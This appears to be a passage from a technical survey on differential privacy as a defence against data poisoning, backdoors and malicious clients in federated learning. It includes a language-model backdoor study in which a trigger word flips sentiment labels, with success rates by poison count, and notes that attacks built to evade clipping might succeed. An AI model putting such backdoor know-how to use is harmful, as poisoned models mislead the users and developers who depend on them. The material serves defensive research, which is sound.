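The definition covers a change to one record, but an attacker usually poisons several. Let p_k be the probability that training produces a backdoored model when k records are poisoned. Each extra poisoned record changes the dataset by one record, so

p_k ≤ e^ε · p_(k−1) + δ

Applying this k times gives the group-privacy bound:

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p_0 + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

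Suppose clean training has a 0.1% chance of producing the unwanted behaviour, ε is 1 and δ is small enough to ignore. Differential privacy then limits that chance to about 0.27% with one poisoned record, 2% with three and 15% with five. With seven, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, and the same happens with a single record when ε is 8.

Under user-level DP, the bound depends on the number of malicious clients, however much data each one poisons. But a malicious client won't clip its own update, so either the server has to clip it or the client has to prove that the update's norm is within the clipping limit.

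### Tests against poisoning

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried DP-SGD as a general defence in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020). They had noticed that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They called any method that reduces these differences gradient shaping. Unlike sanitisation, it doesn't require anyone to decide which examples are poisoned.

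One experiment used a simple classifier trained to tell dresses from coats, with up to 40 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. When the attacker flipped labels at random, the largest amount of poison reduced the model's accuracy by 2.8% without clipping and 1.1% with it. Clipping did not help against a stronger attack from Steinhardt and colleagues, and a tight clipping limit increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Adding noise as well brought no further benefit against either attack.

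Hong and colleagues had more success defending against targeted attacks. DP-SGD stopped an attack that used a single poisoned example and forced attackers to use more poisoned examples in other attacks. Many of the settings that worked added too little noise to give meaningful privacy.

Gradient shaping was weaker against backdoors. When Hong and colleagues put a small white square on some of the images, the poisoned gradients were unusually large at first, but the difference faded as the network learned the trigger, so clipping restrains such an attack mainly in the early stages. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) describes gradient shaping's results against backdoors as not promising, and cites a claim by Jagielski and Oprea that DP itself cannot serve as a defence against poisoning.

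A later test on a language model had more mixed results. Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025), in *AMULET*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B to classify 67,349 extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. They inserted a trigger, the meaningless word "cf", into some extracts and gave those extracts the attacker's label. The table shows how often the trigger then worked.

| Poisoned examples | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
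|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD almost eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned examples but had no useful effect when there were 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise suppress a few poisoned examples because they are outliers, but thousands of them pull the model in a shared direction. Private training reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points with ε = 8 and 7.6 points with ε = 1.

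They link this pattern to the group-privacy bound, but the bound guarantees nothing beyond a handful of examples, so it cannot explain the success against 67. An attack designed to get past clipping might therefore do better with the same number. The results for the two privacy budgets are also close, which suggests that clipping provided most of the protection. Waheed and colleagues cite an earlier analysis with the same conclusion for other models.

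The same paper also tested ONION, a filter that deletes words a language model finds out of place. ONION kept the backdoor's success rate at about 7–8% for most amounts of poison, and close to that for the smallest and largest, while reducing accuracy by roughly two points. However, it has to read every text, and the trigger word, "cf", is easy to spot. DP-SGD doesn't look for suspicious content, but it still needs each example's gradient so it can clip it, and clipping is hard under encryption.

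### Noise that hides the attacker

Local DP creates a different problem for robust rules. Suppose the four honest clients in the five-client example add noise of 8, −12, 3 and −6 to their values of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The server receives

9.0, −10.9, 3.9, −5.0 and −9

The attacker's −9 no longer stands out, and the median is −5.0, which has the wrong sign.

The problem grows with the size of the model. If a client adds noise with standard deviation s to each of d parameters, the squared length of the noise is the sum of d terms that average s², so the noise has length about s√d. Clipping limits the length of the real gradient to C, regardless of d.

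Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out what this does to the standard guarantees. Many proofs for robust rules require the honest gradients to vary little compared with the true gradient:

√(E‖g − ∇F‖²) / ‖∇F‖ ≤ k

Here g is an honest client's gradient, ∇F is the true gradient, and k depends on the rule and the number of attackers. If each client averages a batch of b examples, the noise it needs for one private step is

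s = 2C √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / (bε)

This adds ds² to the variance under the square root. Even if the honest gradients were otherwise identical and as long as clipping allows, the condition would still require

s√d / C ≤ k

For a model with a million parameters, √d is 1,000. With b = 100, δ of one in a million and ε just below 1, s is about 0.106C, so the noise is about 106 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), a rule that averages the n − f updates lying closest together, has k = (n − f)/(√8 f), which is 3.2 for 100 clients with 10 attackers. Each client would need a batch of about 3,300 examples to meet the condition, or 33,000 if the true gradient were a tenth as long, and few phones hold that much data.

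In general, the batch has to grow with √d if the share of attackers stays the same. For Krum and the median, it has to grow with √(nd), so adding clients makes the condition harder to meet. For ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that MDA would need batches of more than 5,000.

Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, with 5 of 11 clients malicious. With batches of 50, training with MDA worked under either the attack or the privacy noise alone, but combining them noticeably reduced the protection. With batches of 500, training worked under both. They therefore conclude that privacy and robustness conflict in practice but are not strictly impossible to combine.

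Their condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a rule may still work when the condition fails. The condition can also fail without privacy noise. In a test from *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), MDA with batches of 32 met the condition with one attacker but not with five.

Clients can also reduce the noise without weakening privacy. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) describes the use of momentum, where a client sends a running average of its noisy gradients:

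m_t = β m_(t−1) + (1 − β) g_t

Because the noise is independent in each round, averaging eventually multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.9, the length of the noise falls by about three quarters. The average uses only values that are already private, so it reveals nothing more. But it includes older gradients, which become out of date as the model changes.

A detector designed to recognise a particular attack can still work when updates contain differential privacy (DP) noise. Bendoukha and colleagues report that their classifier does, because DP gives little protection against property inference. If the noise has standard deviation s in each of d parameters, its total length is about s√d, but its size along any one direction chosen in advance is only about s. This probably helps a classifier that compresses each update to a few numbers. Krum compares whole updates, so all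 the noise affects it.

### The three-way trade-off

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) study what the best possible algorithm can achieve in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They consider n clients, each with m examples, where up to f clients are malicious. The server is honest-but-curious, so everything that passes between it and an honest client must be (ε, δ)-DP for that client's examples. An algorithm is robust with error E if its expected loss on the honest clients' data is within E of the minimum, whichever f clients are malicious.

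They proved that, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, E must be at least

d/(ε²nm²) + (f/n) · 1/(ε²m²) + (f/n) · G²

where G² limits how much the honest clients' gradients may differ. Privacy alone causes the error d/(ε²nm²), and robustness alone causes (f/n)G². The remaining term, (f/n)/(ε²m²), arises only when an algorithm has to provide both.

To prove that the extra error from combining privacy and robustness is unavoidable, Allouah and colleagues show how to use any private, robust algorithm to estimate the average of a single dataset. They give the algorithm that dataset and n − 1 invented ones, f filled with −1 and the others with +1. The algorithm can't tell which clients are malicious, so its answer must be close to the average of every group of n − f clients. This yields an estimate of the single dataset's average with an error of at most about (n − f)/(f + 1) times E. Earlier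 work had shown that a private estimate from m examples must have an error of at least about 1/(ε²m²), so E must be at least about (f + 1)/(n − f) times that.

The full theorem assumes a very strict privacy budget. With 100 clients and 1,000 examples each, ε could be at most about 0.007. But the proof of the joint cost holds for ε up to 1, with some conditions on δ.

The extra error from combining privacy with robustness is also small for large models. It equals the error from privacy alone multiplied by f/d, which is 1/100,000 with 10 attackers (f) and a million parameters (d). In the known analyses, this extra error is d times larger for the median and similar rules, so in the same example it would be ten times the error from privacy alone.

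Allouah and colleagues designed a rule, SMEA, that avoids the extra factor. For every group of n − f updates, it measures the variance along the direction in which the group varies most, then averages the updates in the group where this variance is lowest. This helps because random noise spreads over all directions, while attackers who want to move the model have to push in a particular one. But with 100 clients, 10 of them attackers, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, so SMEA is practical only for very small systems.

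These results concern loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues studied the gap between performance on training data and on new data in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (2026). When privacy is weak, adding noise widens the gap, but beyond a certain level, more noise narrows it. Their explanation is that attackers do the most harm when they can tell whether particular examples are in the honest clients' data, and enough noise prevents this. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean a better model, because a model that learns nothing performs equally badly on both kinds of data.

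### Noise that partly cancels

Clients can avoid much of the accuracy loss from local DP if they share random numbers. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) presents an algorithm, CAFCOR, that does this. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret seed, and in every round both use it to generate the same noise. One client adds the noise and the other subtracts it, so it cancels in the total like the masks in secure aggregation.

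Unlike those masks, CAFCOR's noise is limited, so the server can still look for attackers in the noisy updates. Each client also adds a little noise of its own, which stays in the total and protects the finished model.

The server's filter, CAF, resembles RandEigen but reduces the weight of suspicious updates instead of removing them at random. CAF runs much faster than SMEA. The table compares the error caused by privacy noise, ignoring constants, for 100 clients.

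| Trust model | Error | Relative to central DP with 5 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Central DP, no attackers | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| CAFCOR | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 6 |
| Local DP, no attackers | d/(nε²) | 100 |

These formulas treat a client's whole dataset as one record. Replacing CAF with the trimmed mean would multiply CAFCOR's error by roughly the number of clients.

In tests with 5 of 100 clients malicious, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on clothing images. These results matched training under central DP without attackers, while training under local DP reached roughly 30% at most. When the malicious clients gave their seeds to the server, CAFCOR's accuracy on digits fell by 8 percentage points.

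The privacy budgets in these tests were very loose, with ε between 26 and 40. Even ε = 26.4 allows one client's data to make a result about 300 billion times as likely, so it guarantees almost no privacy. The honest clients also had similar data. The experiments support the ranking of the trust models, but don't show that CAFCOR gives useful accuracy under strong privacy.

*Local Differential Privacy with Correlated Noise Achieves Central-DP Optimal Cost* (2026) extends the idea beyond Gaussian noise. When clients compute a sum, independent noise makes the error grow in proportion to the number of clients, whereas correlated noise can keep it constant. The result leaves open how clients should generate this correlated noise efficiently and securely.

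### Adding noise after the filter

If the clients trust the server, it can filter the original updates and add noise only to the result. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026). Requiring both robustness and privacy multiplies the bound's privacy term by only 1 + f/n, where f of the n clients are malicious. This factor is 1.25 when a quarter of the clients are malicious.

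A robust rule can still require more noise than plain averaging, because the noise has to hide the largest change one honest client can cause. With the median, if half of the other clients send −1 and half send 1, the last client decides whether the result is −1 or 1, even among a million clients. The trimmed mean averages many values, so one client's influence shrinks as the number of clients grows. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, the trimmed mean needs about 2.2 times as much noise as a plain average when a quarter of the clients are malicious.

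Their algorithm, ByzULDP, reduces the noise further by mixing each update with the previous round's noisy result before filtering:

M_i = β R + (1 − β) m_i

where R is the previous result and m_i is client i's update. Only the second part depends on the client's new data, so its possible influence, and the noise needed to hide it, shrinks by a factor of 1 − β.

Xiang and colleagues tested this on images of digits and clothing with 1,000 clients, 250 of them malicious. Each client had images from only two classes. The trimmed mean consistently gave the best accuracy under DP and also beat CAFCOR, while the median was too inaccurate to be useful. The trimmed mean does badly in CAFCOR's analysis because it has to filter updates that are already noisy, whereas ByzULDP adds noise after the filtering.

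The proofs for CAFCOR and ByzULDP assume that gradients never exceed a fixed length. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) presents Byz-Clip21-SGD2M, which combines clipping, a robust rule and two forms of momentum. Its convergence proof assumes a smooth loss and a limit on how often extreme gradient noise occurs.

### Encryption without noise

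Encryption hides updates without changing their values, so it does not cause this loss of accuracy. Some encrypted systems round numbers or approximate comparisons to save computing time, and this can affect accuracy.

Encrypting a robust rule mainly adds computation and communication, which better protocols and faster hardware can reduce. Only more data, more clients, a looser privacy budget or a different trust model can reduce the error that DP noise causes.

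Cryptography or protected hardware can, however, replace the trusted server that central DP needs. It would filter the original updates and add noise once before releasing the result. The clients would get the lower error of central DP, provided that the hardware or protocol did not leak secret data.
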